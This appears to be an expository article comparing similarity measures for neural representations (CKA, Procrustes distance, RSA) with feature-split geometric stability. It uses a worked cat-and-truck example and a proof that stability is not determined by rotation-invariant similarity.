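# The stability of a neural representation's geometry, and how it differs from similarity

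## What it means for a representation's structure to be recoverable

A neural representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a brain or an artificial neural network. When a monkey looks at a photograph, each of a few hundred recorded neurons fires at some rate. When an image classifier processes the same photograph, one of its layers produces a list of perhaps 768 numbers. A single pattern means little, so researchers collect the patterns for many inputs and look at the distances between them. These distances define the geometry of the representation. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain areas with each other and with models, and machine-learning researchers use it to compare layers and training methods.

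Most of this work is about whether two representations match. Two common measures of this, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance, are unaffected by rotating either representation. Stability concerns a single representation, and whether the geometry found in it would be found again using other evidence about it, such as half of the neurons or half of the trials. The answer depends on the evidence as well as the representation, so the word "stability" needs some care.

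### Four inputs and their distances

A small example can introduce the tools. Suppose the inputs are photographs of a cat and a truck, each taken once by day and once by night, and a system responds to them with four features. The numbers come from a proof in *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026).

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, day | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
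| Cat, night | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Truck, day | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Truck, night | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A table like this, with one row per input and one column per feature, is called a representation matrix, X. Features 1 and 3 separate cats from trucks, while features 2 and 4, which have smaller values, separate day from night.

We can compare two rows by their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the two cats, this is 4 − 1 + 4 − 1 = 6. The cat by day has an inner product of 10 with itself, −6 with the truck by day and −10 with the truck by night. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, is the table of all sixteen inner products.

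Inner products grow with the size of the numbers in a row, and often only the direction of a pattern is of interest. Dividing an inner product by the lengths of both rows leaves the cosine of the angle between them, and cosine distance is one minus that cosine. It runs from 0 for two patterns that point the same way, through 1 for patterns at right angles, to 2 for exact opposites. Every row here has length √10, so the two cats lie 1 − 6/10 = 0.4 apart. The other distances follow in the same way:

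| | Cat, day | Cat, night | Truck, day | Truck, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, day | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Cat, night | 0.4 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Truck, day | 1.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Truck, night | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

This table is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. In this representation the object matters more than the light, since changing the object moves a photograph by 1.6 and changing the light moves it by 0.4. The table doesn't show which feature produced these distances. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) explains that considering distances means abstracting from the roles of individual neurons, which allows direct comparison between two people, between species, or between a brain and a computer model.

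Researchers usually compare two RDMs over the same inputs by correlating them, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). A common choice is Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank within its own RDM and then correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means that both RDMs put the pairs of inputs in the same order from nearest to farthest, a value near 0 means that the orders have no consistent relation, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Because only the order matters, stretching all the distances in one RDM by the same factor doesn't change the correlation.

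An orthogonal rotation turns all the points together about the origin, which changes their coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. Mathematicians also count mirror reflections as orthogonal rotations. Raju rotates the example in the plane of features 1 and 3. The row for the cat by day changes from (2, 1, 2, 1) to (−0.4, 1, 2.8, 1), but its inner product with the other cat row is still 6, and every other entry of the Gram matrix and the RDM is also unchanged. A measure computed from the Gram matrix, such as CKA, therefore gives the same result for both versions.

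The rotation does, however, change the distances computed from only half of the features. Before it, features 1 and 2 alone give exactly the same six distances as features 3 and 4 alone. After it, the cat by day is close to the truck by day (0.28) and far from the other cat (1.72) in features 1 and 2, but far from the truck (1.77) and close to the other cat (0.23) in features 3 and 4. The distances computed from all the features together stay the same. Whether the structure can be recovered from half of the features therefore depends on the native basis, which is the set of coordinates in which a network's or a recording's values are given.

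### Stable when what changes?

Calling a geometry stable without specifying what varies is an incomplete claim. At least five things can vary, and each requires different data.

Splitting the coordinates is the least demanding. A researcher randomly divides the features into two halves, computes an RDM from each, correlates the two RDMs, and averages the result over many such splits. Raju calls this average feature-split stability. It needs no labels or second system, and it is the only one of the five cases in which a single matrix without repeats is enough. In the example, the four features can be divided into pairs in three ways. Two of these give each half one object feature and one light feature, and the RDMs agree perfectly. The third puts both object features in one half and both light features in the other. The object half then has the two cats at distance 0 and every cat at distance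 2 from every truck, while the light half has the cat by day at distance 0 from the truck by day. The Spearman correlation between these two RDMs is −0.5. Agreement is high when the features carry the structure redundantly, and it drops when different features carry different parts of it. This matters to anyone who works with only some of the coordinates, for instance by pruning a network or training a classifier on selected units.

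The older concern, which comes from neuroscience, is whether the structure can be recovered from repeated measurements. A neuron does not fire identically each time the same picture appears, so experimenters show each picture many times and average the responses. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a 2024 Perspective, describes this averaging as a way to remove variability unrelated to the stimulus, and notes that a population carrying no information about the stimuli would produce an RDM of unstructured noise. One can check for this by splitting the trials for each picture in half, computing an RDM from the averages of each half using every neuron, and correlating the two RDMs. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, a study of recordings from mice, treats this trial-split reliability as an established procedure of RSA. His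 main analysis used two repetitions per condition in each half, so it excluded any condition with fewer than four usable trials.

Trial-split reliability can't be computed from a single matrix of averaged responses, because averaging removes the variation between trials. The test is also of little interest for a trained network with its random components switched off. Such a network produces the same output every time it is given the same photograph, so its trial-split reliability is always 1, whatever its feature-split stability.

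Distances measured on a fresh sample of inputs are hard to compare with the originals. The cosine distance between two photographs does not depend on the other photographs in the set, unless the researcher has centred or rescaled the features using the whole set. Two samples will therefore agree automatically on the distances between any photographs they share, and if they share none, there are no matching pairs to compare. One option is to compare a summary of each sample instead. Raju does this by computing feature-split stability for 15 vision models on two image collections, once from 400 images and once from 1,600, and finds an average absolute difference of 0.0115. This is good evidence that the score depends little on the number of images, within that range and for those collections, but it does not show that the same pairs of images would be close together in another network or recording.

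Similar labels can refer to different ways of splitting the data. *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity* (2026), a paper on how the hippocampus encodes space, splits the neurons into halves and also draws random subsets of 40% of the spatial bins, the small patches into which the analysis divides the environment. It calls the draws of bins "sample-split stability". In the current text of *Geometric Stability*, Raju uses almost the same label for a split over repeated observations of the same conditions. A reader who relies on the label alone could easily mistake a result about new places for one about noisy trials.

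To test stability under retraining, a researcher trains a second network with the same recipe but different random starting numbers. The two networks end up with different internals, and feature 1 of one has no particular relation to feature 1 of the other. The researcher therefore passes the same inputs through both and compares the two matrices with RSA or with a measure that ignores rotation. This is formally a similarity comparison, but its purpose is to learn what the training recipe reliably produces. Some disagreement may be harmless. Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest that the overall geometry may differ between people, or between networks trained from different random seeds, even where neighbouring inputs remain neighbours. They hypothesize that the large distances are idiosyncratic because once two stimuli are easy to tell apart, it hardly matters how much farther apart they are.

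Neuroscientists speak of representational drift when responses change over days or weeks, often while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Raju separates drift from change over minutes within a single recording session, which his mouse study measures. Measuring either kind of change requires responses to the same inputs at two or more known times. A noisy system also requires repeats, because two noisy RDMs will disagree even if nothing has changed between them. Raju therefore splits the same trials into halves in two ways. The first split puts early trials in one half and late trials in the other, and the second mixes early and late trials in both. Noise that does not depend on time should affect both splits alike, so a difference between them points to change during the session. The task is easier for an artificial network, because two saved copies, one from before some further training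 and one from after, give two matrices with hardly any measurement noise.

### Agreement between halves

The logic of trial splits and feature splits comes from the theory of mental tests, where reliability means agreement between two partial measurements of the same thing. An examiner who has given a fifty-question test only once can score the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions separately. If the pupils rank in nearly the same order on both halves, the test is measuring something consistently, but the agreement doesn't show whether that something is arithmetic or, say, reading speed.

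The two halves of a representation can agree closely even when it is useless, and disagree even when it is complete. In the example of the cat and the truck, suppose all four features responded only to the light. Every division into halves would agree perfectly, but nobody could tell a cat from a truck. If there were instead only two features, one for the object and one for the light, the two halves would disagree, with a correlation of −0.5, although anyone could read off both facts about every photograph without error. The documentation for Shesha, Raju's software for his measures, warns that a high score does not establish that a representation contains correct information, that a low score does not establish that information is missing, and that neither shows that the system makes causal use of what the representation contains.

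Reliability differs from decoding, in which a researcher trains a classifier to read a chosen variable from the activity. A classifier that detects cats needs only one usable direction in the representation and doesn't have to use the rest. Reliability, measured as the correlation between two RDMs, depends on every pair of inputs, including pairs that no task requires telling apart.

The analogy with mental tests fits trials better than coordinates. Trials are interchangeable samples of one response if nothing drifts, so disagreement between two halves of the trials is measurement error, and more trials will reduce it. Recorded neurons are also a sample, drawn from the many more in the tissue, but different neurons may serve different functions. A network layer's 768 coordinates are not a sample, because they are all the coordinates it has. If two halves of them disagree, the cause is how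 the layer spreads its information over its units, not measurement error. Raju accepts much of this. He calls the analogy useful but limited, and says that a low score need not have the same cause in a brain recording as in a trained model.

### Where the term comes from

Raju introduced the term "geometric stability" for this property in a preprint submitted on 14 January 2026, where it meant how reliably a geometry holds up under perturbation in general. The sixth version of the preprint limits the term to recovery from subsets of the coordinates and omits the first version's main finding, that stability and similarity are uncorrelated.

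The term "geometric stability" has other meanings. *Geometric Stability of Representation Manifolds as a Training-Free Diagnostic* uses it for how little an image model's representation distorts when the images are cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered, and measures this with Procrustes analysis. In Raju's own mouse study, which appeared in June 2026 as *Geometric Stability of Neural Population Codes*, it meant agreement across trials. The word "stability" in that title was later changed to "reliability".

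No independent replication or critique of the feature-split results appears to have come out by early December 2026. The hippocampus paper applies the measure without testing it. Most of the direct evidence comes from the person who proposed the measure, and some of it has changed between versions.

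## Studies of what CKA and Procrustes distance measure

CKA and Procrustes distance both compare two representation matrices, X and Y, whose rows stand for the same inputs in the same order. Researchers first centre each feature by subtracting its average over the inputs. They can then compute both measures from one table, XᵀY, which has a row for each feature of X and a column for each feature of Y. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two features' values, and it is large when the two features rise and fall together.

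### The two formulas

Linear CKA, the version in general use, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm). Multiplying the matching entries of the two Gram matrices and adding up the products gives the same numerator. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the Gram matrices, if we treat each as one long list of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1.

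For Procrustes distance, one rotates or reflects Y until it lies as close as possible to X, and adds up the squared differences that remain:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal rotations Q. If one matrix has fewer features, columns of zeros make up the difference. The last term contains the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. A singular value decomposition pairs directions in X with directions in Y, and each singular value gives the strength with which the two representations vary together along one pair. The numerator of CKA uses the same singular values but squares them before adding.

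Neither CKA nor Procrustes distance changes when a representation is rotated. CKA depends only on the Gram matrices, and rotating X by Q preserves its Gram matrix because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Procrustes distance is the smallest distance between the two matrices over all rotations of one of them, so rotating a matrix beforehand only changes which rotation gives that minimum.

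The photographs of the cat and the truck are a convenient example because their four features already average zero. Let X be the full table and let Y contain only features 1 and 3, so that Y varies with the object but not with the light. Four entries of XᵀY are 16 and the rest are 0, so their squares add up to 1,024. The Gram matrices of X and Y have norms of √1,088 (about 33) and 32, so CKA is 1,024 / (33 × 32), or 0.97. The only nonzero singular value of XᵀY is 32, ‖X‖² is 40 and ‖Y‖² is 32, so the squared Procrustes distance is 40 + 32 − 2 × 32 = 8, which is the variation due to light that Y lacks.

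This distance depends on the scale of the numbers. Dividing the nuclear norm by ‖X‖‖Y‖ removes the scale and gives a quantity called normalised Bures similarity. Its arccosine is an angle, the angular Procrustes distance, which researchers can convert to a score between 0 and 1. Here are the scores for a Y that keeps only the object features and for one that keeps only the light features:

| What Y keeps | CKA | Normalised Bures similarity | Angular Procrustes score |
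|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Light only | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Light accounts for a fifth of the variation in X. Removing it completely lowers CKA by 0.03 and the angular Procrustes score by 0.30. CKA falls less because it depends on squared variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the general rule by replacing one principal component of a dataset with noise of equal variance. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary, ranked by variance. After the replacement, CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and normalised Bures similarity falls in proportion to the variance itself. A component with a tenth of the leading component's variance therefore has a hundredth of its effect on CKA. The angular Procrustes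 score is even more sensitive to small components than Bures similarity, because it takes the arccosine of that similarity, which is steep near a perfect match.

### Tests against behaviour

Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Its early appeal was that it could match corresponding layers across networks. If two networks have the same architecture but different random initial weights, layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 2. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reports that CKA reliably identified the corresponding layers, while several other measures did not.

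In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a good measure of dissimilarity should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay low for changes that don't. They compared CKA and Procrustes distance with projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which looks for the directions in which two representations correlate best and gives much less weight to variance than the other two do.

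In one study, researchers removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model whose layers have 768 features, starting with the smallest components. After each removal, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell positive from negative sentences. As a baseline for each distance measure, they used the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. The CKA distance between the original and reduced representations did not exceed its baseline until 97% of the components were gone, by which time the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, with 50% being chance. Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline when about 85% were gone and accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA when about 55% were gone and accuracy was 75%.

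PWCCA, however, performed poorly on models trained from different random seeds. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA performed better on this test, and Procrustes distance ranked between the two.

The main experiment replaced these intuitive tests with correlations. The researchers took a set of representations, picked the one with the best accuracy as a reference, and checked whether representations farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The Spearman correlations for some of the language tests were as follows:

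| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Components removed and training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences built to defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
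| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance is the most consistent of the three, but its lead over CKA is small. It averages 0.580 over all the language tests, against 0.557 for CKA, and CKA is very slightly ahead on image models, at 0.307 against 0.303. No measure did well in the last two rows. The third row complicates the complaint about random seeds. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed behaved quite differently on unusual sentences, and the measures partly detected this difference, which a measure that treated all seeds as equivalent would have missed.

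Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys, using five datasets from different experiments and brain areas. During this process, they tested how well a classifier could read the task from the adjusted noise. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. When noise optimised for CKA had a nearly perfect score against these recordings, a classifier was still worse at telling from the noise than from the recordings which feature the animal was supposed to attend to. Some versions of ridge regression, a common alternative that predicts the recordings from the model, had the same weakness even with cross-validation.

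No single score was good for every measure and dataset. For one dataset, the score at which the synthetic data contained 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 might be good for that dataset, but a good score for another dataset had to be above 0.8.

Networks are not normally trained by optimising noise, so although the experiment shows what a high score does not guarantee, it does not show how often a trained network would score highly without it. But the researchers also compared ordinary trained recurrent networks with two of the datasets, and which networks scored as most like the brain depended on the measure used.

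### The case for the measures

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes the heavy weighting of large components look less arbitrary. It models a downstream neuron that estimates some quantity from a representation by taking a weighted sum of its features. Let z be the list of target values, one per input. The weights are chosen to make the neuron's output agree with z, with a penalty on large weights. Up to a constant, the best output is then XXᵀz from X and YYᵀz from Y.

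The inner product of these two outputs measures how much the two readouts agree on this target. Averaging it over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated across inputs gives the numerator of CKA. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the same averages for X with itself and Y with itself gives CKA exactly. So linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between optimal linear readouts.

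On this account, CKA favours high-variance directions because reading out a low-variance one takes large weights, and large weights are penalised. That penalty is reasonable for a neuron that has to build and maintain its synapses. Penalising the readout's activity instead of its weights leads to canonical correlation analysis, in which variance plays no part, so the choice between the measures depends partly on which penalty suits the readout.

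The average runs over every possible target, including ones that no animal or network would ever need. In the example of the cat and the truck, CKA is 0.97 for a representation from which nobody could tell day from night, because that distinction contributes little to the average. The result of Harvey and colleagues is therefore compatible with those of Ding and Cloos, since a score that is exactly right about the average readout can still be badly wrong about a particular one. A researcher interested in a particular task can compare the readouts for that task directly.

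Procrustes distance offers a stronger guarantee than CKA. Harvey and colleagues derive bounds which imply that, after suitable normalisation, two representations at a small Procrustes distance also have similar optimal readouts on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between their Gram matrices occupies few dimensions. If the difference is spread over many, the readouts can be similar on average while the Procrustes distance is large. Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they optimised CKA and angular Procrustes scores together on one of the monkey datasets. A high angular Procrustes score required a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

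Researchers who compare many networks at once, for instance to sort them into clusters, face a separate difficulty. Clustering methods generally assume the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour never be shorter than the direct route. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that the usual distances based on CKA and RSA can violate it. In the example, if we take one minus CKA as the distance, the full table lies 0.03 from the object-only version and 0.76 from the light-only version, a detour of 0.79, yet those two versions lie 1 apart. Using the arccosine of CKA instead fixes this. The distances become 14, 76 and 90 degrees, so the detour is exactly as long as the direct route. Procrustes distance satisfies the inequality without modification. Williams and colleagues used such metrics on recordings from mouse visual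 cortex and on a database of 432,000 artificial networks.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a critique from May 2026, accepts the readout interpretation and adds that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance were never meant to establish that two systems share a mechanism. It examines how neurons within a population relate to one another and finds differences that these measures miss. It also cites model-recovery experiments by Avitan and Golan (2025), in which the model that scored highest by linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data.

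### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens to CKA when some of the points in a representation move away together. Suppose a fraction ρ of the points stay where they are and the others all shift by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows without limit, the CKA between the original and the shifted version approaches

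ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the mean of the unmoved points) / (mean squared length of all points) × √PR.

The participation ratio (PR) is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the principal components. It estimates how many dimensions the data effectively fill.

The formula also covers a single outlier, since after centring it makes no difference whether one point moves away from the rest or the rest move away from it. For the photograph of the cat by day, ρ is 1/4, the ratio of squared lengths is 1, and PR is 40²/1,088, or 1.47. Moving this photograph far away lowers CKA to 1/3 × 1.21, or about 0.40, although the other three do not move. With 10,000 inputs, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001 and CKA's limit is close to zero. Outliers also strongly affect Procrustes distance. For a point of typical length, the same limit for normalised Bures similarity is 0.58 with four photographs and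 around 0.01 with 10,000.

The researchers tried this on a small image classifier. They took the responses of the last layer before the output to 10,000 images, then shifted the responses to one class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA between the original and shifted responses quickly dropped towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the response to just one image had a similar effect, but only over a much greater distance, so an outlier has to be extreme to lower CKA this much.

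The researchers then retrained the classifier to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. A version with high CKA between its first and last layers reached 85.4%, one with high CKA between all layers 85.5%, and one with low CKA between all layers 85.4%. The researchers could also make the chart of CKA between layers look like a carrot or a Christmas tree. In the version with high CKA between all layers, they found that part of a single class had moved away from everything else, much as the theorem would suggest.

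Whether this counts against CKA depends on what it is used to measure. The points had moved, so the geometry was different, but the later layers did not use the difference. Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to discredit CKA and that some of the changes they study may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures, particularly for downloaded models whose training the user did not control.

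### Too few inputs and too few neurons

Brain data raise a different problem, because a scan may yield a thousand measurements for each of a few hundred images. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, computed CKA between unrelated tables of random numbers. One had 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and the other had 1,024 rows and anywhere from 10 to 250,000 columns. The score should have been near zero throughout, but it climbed as the columns multiplied. An approximation they quote from earlier statistical work simplifies to

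CKA ≈ √[P₁/(P₁ + N + 1)] × √[P₂/(P₂ + N + 1)]

for N inputs and P₁ and P₂ features. The score approaches 1 when both tables have far more features than inputs.

This can distort comparisons between brain areas. The brain-scan data that Murphy and colleagues used covered 720 images, with an average of 997 measurements per image from the primary visual cortex and 112 from a face-selective area in the left hemisphere. If the data were pure noise, the formula would give the first area a score of about 0.76 against a network layer with a very large number of features, and the second about 0.37, entirely because the first area has more measurements.

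The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are always positive and grow with the number of features, while the inner products between different random inputs scatter around zero. Two unrelated Gram matrices therefore resemble each other because both have large diagonal entries. Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero, centres the remaining entries with slightly altered divisors (n − 2 for the row and column sums, and (n − 1)(n − 2) for the total), and leaves the diagonals at zero. The usual ratio then ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for unrelated data. The 2020 study of wide and deep networks already used Gram matrices with zeroed diagonals to compute CKA in small batches.

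Murphy and colleagues also shuffled the brain responses so that they no longer matched the right images. This hardly lowered the ordinary CKA between the responses and two image networks. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered scans. It also recovered the known pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers. It showed no match for magnetic recordings from the same image collection, which the researchers attributed to their processing of a noisy signal. The shuffled control is easy to run and would expose this bias in any study that had missed it.

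Debiasing removes a systematic error, but a small sample of inputs still gives an uncertain score. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that gives more weight to near neighbours needed 30,000. Williams and colleagues found that one form of Procrustes distance, measured on convolutional networks, was still rising at 10,000 inputs.

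Recording only some of the neurons, by contrast, makes CKA too low on average, as Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. Sampling adds random error to the entries of the Gram matrix. These errors cancel on average in the numerator of CKA, but in the denominator they are squared and accumulate, so the ratio shrinks. Sampling preserves the strong principal components but mixes the weak ones together.

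The two findings are compatible because they concern different samples. Murphy and colleagues aim to estimate the score that infinitely many inputs would give, whereas Kang and colleagues keep the set of inputs fixed and aim to estimate the score that the complete population of neurons would give. A study with few images and few neurons needs both corrections, but debiased CKA, as Murphy and colleagues use it, corrects only for the limited number of images.

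To correct for missing neurons, Kang and colleagues assume that the variances of the population's components fall off as a power law. They estimate the steepness of the fall-off from the recorded neurons, calculate how much blurring to expect, and work backwards to the overlaps that would have produced the observed ones. On artificial data from two identical populations, where the true CKA is 1, the method's estimate was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. They also built a case with 200 inputs and 30 neurons in which sampling reversed the ranking of two models, because the better model resembled the brain mainly in its weaker components.

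The evidence from real recordings is weaker. When applied to 20 of 103 neurons from the monkey visual area V2, the correction raised the similarity of every model plotted. Nobody knows the true values for the whole area, so this shows the direction and size of the correction but not its accuracy. The method also assumes that averaging over trials has already removed most of the measurement noise. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists both sampling problems as known biases and also argues that none of the usual measures suits representations lying on strongly curved surfaces. It proposes a measure based on ranks instead.

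### Good similarity scores and recoverability

If all these repairs worked, a researcher with plenty of inputs, a record of every neuron and no outliers could trust the score as a measure of whether two representations match. The researcher still couldn't use it to tell whether half the features of either one would recover its geometry, because CKA and Procrustes distance depend only on what a rotation leaves unchanged. Recovery from half the features can change under rotation, as the rotated table of the cat and the truck showed.

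A separate measure of stability would be needed even if CKA had no faults. If the case for one rested on CKA being biased or easy to manipulate, a better estimator of similarity would answer it. In the current text of *Geometric Stability*, Raju uses the studies of similarity measures correctly, citing Davari, Murphy and Cloos for the limits of similarity scores and Harvey for their useful interpretation, and then saying that none of this work addresses how one representation's geometry is distributed over its coordinates.

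Work on missing neurons comes closest to measuring stability, because it measures how well part of a population reproduces the geometry of the whole. To check their theory, Kang and colleagues compare the full activity of a layer in an image network with samples of it, and CKA between the two drops sharply when the samples are small. But each "neuron" in their samples is a random mixture of all the original units, so the expected drop in CKA depends on the variances of the components, the number of inputs and the number of sampled neurons, but not on the native basis. When half of the actual units are missing instead, the drop can differ greatly between two layers with identical component variances, depending on which units carry which components.

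Some of the criticisms also apply to feature-split stability, because Raju's score is an RSA comparison between two halves of one representation. The score correlates only the distances between different inputs, so it avoids the inflated diagonal. But strong features can still dominate it, because they largely determine the cosine distances in whichever half they fall. The distances in the two halves can therefore correlate well because of large differences between inputs, while a weaker distinction, such as that between day and night, contributes little to the score.

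## Mathematical definition of stability and proof that it differs from similarity

Feature-split stability, written S, has a one-line definition. The four photographs of the cat and the truck are enough to prove that neither CKA nor Procrustes distance determines its value.

### How to calculate S

The calculation starts from a single representation matrix X with n inputs and d features. Raju's procedure has four steps:

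1. Divide the d features at random into two equal halves, A and B.
2. Compute an RDM from each half, using cosine distance.
3. List the n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal of each RDM, and take the Spearman correlation between the two lists.
4. Repeat this K times with fresh random divisions and average the correlations. The default is K = 30.

In symbols,

S(X) = E[ρ(D(X_A), D(X_B))],

where D(X_A) is the list of distances computed from the features in A, ρ is the Spearman correlation, and E is the average over all equal divisions. A layer with 768 features has more than 10²²⁹ such divisions, so thirty random ones give an estimate of S.

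The calculation fails if an input's values in one half are all zero, because its pattern there has no direction and the cosine is undefined. It also fails if all the distances in one half are equal, because they then have no order to correlate. Raju's proofs assume that neither happens. Either problem is rare in a wide layer but could occur in a small group of neurons that are often silent.

The estimate is precise. Raju repeated the calculation for the 15 vision models above with a different random seed for the divisions, and the results differed by 0.0047 on average and 0.0142 at most. Going from 400 images to 1,600 changed the scores by 0.0115 on average. The models' scores ranged from about 0.25 to 0.80, so both errors are small compared with the differences between models. As a check at the low end of the scale, a table of random numbers with 500 rows and 128 columns scored 0.0027. A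 reader can therefore take a reported difference of 0.1 between two models as more than an accident of the random divisions, though this precision doesn't show that S measures anything useful.

### Four tables with the same Gram matrix

The four features in the example give X the columns 2u, v, 2u and v, where u = (1, 1, −1, −1) separates cats from trucks and v = (1, −1, 1, −1) separates day from night. With only the three divisions described earlier, we can compute S exactly.

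Two of the divisions put one copy of 2u and one of v in each half, so the correlation is 1.

The third separates the object features from the light features and gives −1/2. To see why, sort the six pairs of photographs into three groups of two:

| Pairs of photographs | Distance in object half | Rank | Distance in light half | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, different light | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
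| Different object, same light | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both different | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

Tied distances share the average of the ranks they occupy. The mean rank is 3.5, so every rank lies either 2 below the mean or 1 above it. The product of the two deviations is −2 for each of the first four pairs and 1 for each of the last two, which adds up to −6. The squared deviations in each half add up to 12, so the correlation is −6/12, or −1/2. The average over the three divisions is

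S = (1 + 1 − 1/2) / 3 = 1/2.

Raju then rotates the table in the plane of features 1 and 3, which turns the columns into −0.4u, v, 2.8u and v. Photographs with the same light are now closest in features 1 and 2, and photographs of the same object are closest in features 3 and 4. Pairs that differ in both object and light are farthest apart in both halves. The distance ranks in each half are 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, with deviations of −2, 0 and 2. Only the pairs that differ in both object and light contribute to the sum of products, which is 8, while the squared deviations in each half add up to 16, so the correlation is 1/2. Pairing feature 1 with 4 also gives 1/2, and pairing it with 3, which separates object from light, gives −1/2 as before, so S falls to 1/6.

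In principal-component coordinates, the first component combines the two object features into 2.8u and the second combines the two light features into 1.4v. The other two components have no variance and can be dropped. The two remaining columns can be divided in only one way, object against light, so S is −1/2.

A rotation can also raise S. One such rotation replaces features 1 and 2 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and does the same with features 3 and 4. The cat by day becomes (2.1, 0.7, 2.1, 0.7). Every feature now depends on both the object and the light, but more strongly on the object. All three divisions give a correlation of 1, because even two copies of one feature put the photographs in the same order as two copies of the other.

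| Coordinates | Cat, day | Correlations | S | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 2, 1) | 1, 1, −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 3 rotated | (−0.4, 1, 2.8, 1) | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Principal components | (2.8, 1.4) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Object and light mixed in every feature | (2.1, 0.7, 2.1, 0.7) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four tables have the same Gram matrix, 8uuᵀ + 2vvᵀ, so CKA between any two of them is exactly 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But S is not the same for all four, so it cannot be calculated from the Gram matrix, and no measure that ignores rotation can determine it.

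S does not determine similarity either. Suppose all four features respond only to the object in one system and only to the light in another. S is 1 for both systems, but the CKA between them is 0 because u and v are uncorrelated.

To show that the effect is not limited to four photographs, Raju adds an example with 200 inputs and 64 features, in which a rotation lowers S from 0.903 to −0.008. The rotation removes nearly all the agreement between halves but leaves every distance computed from the complete set of features unchanged.

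The proof shows that S can change when similarity doesn't, and the table shows S both rising and falling. Principal-component coordinates usually lower S on real networks, but Raju is explicit that this is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof also leaves open how closely S and CKA are correlated among networks that people actually train. Different quantities can be correlated even when neither determines the other, as height and weight are in most populations.

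### Which changes affect S

Raju proves that S stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same nonzero number, and when the features are put in a different order. The other entries in this table follow from the formulas for S and CKA:

| Change to the representation | Effect on S | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every value by one nonzero number | None | 1 |
| Reorder features, or reverse the sign of some | None | 1 |
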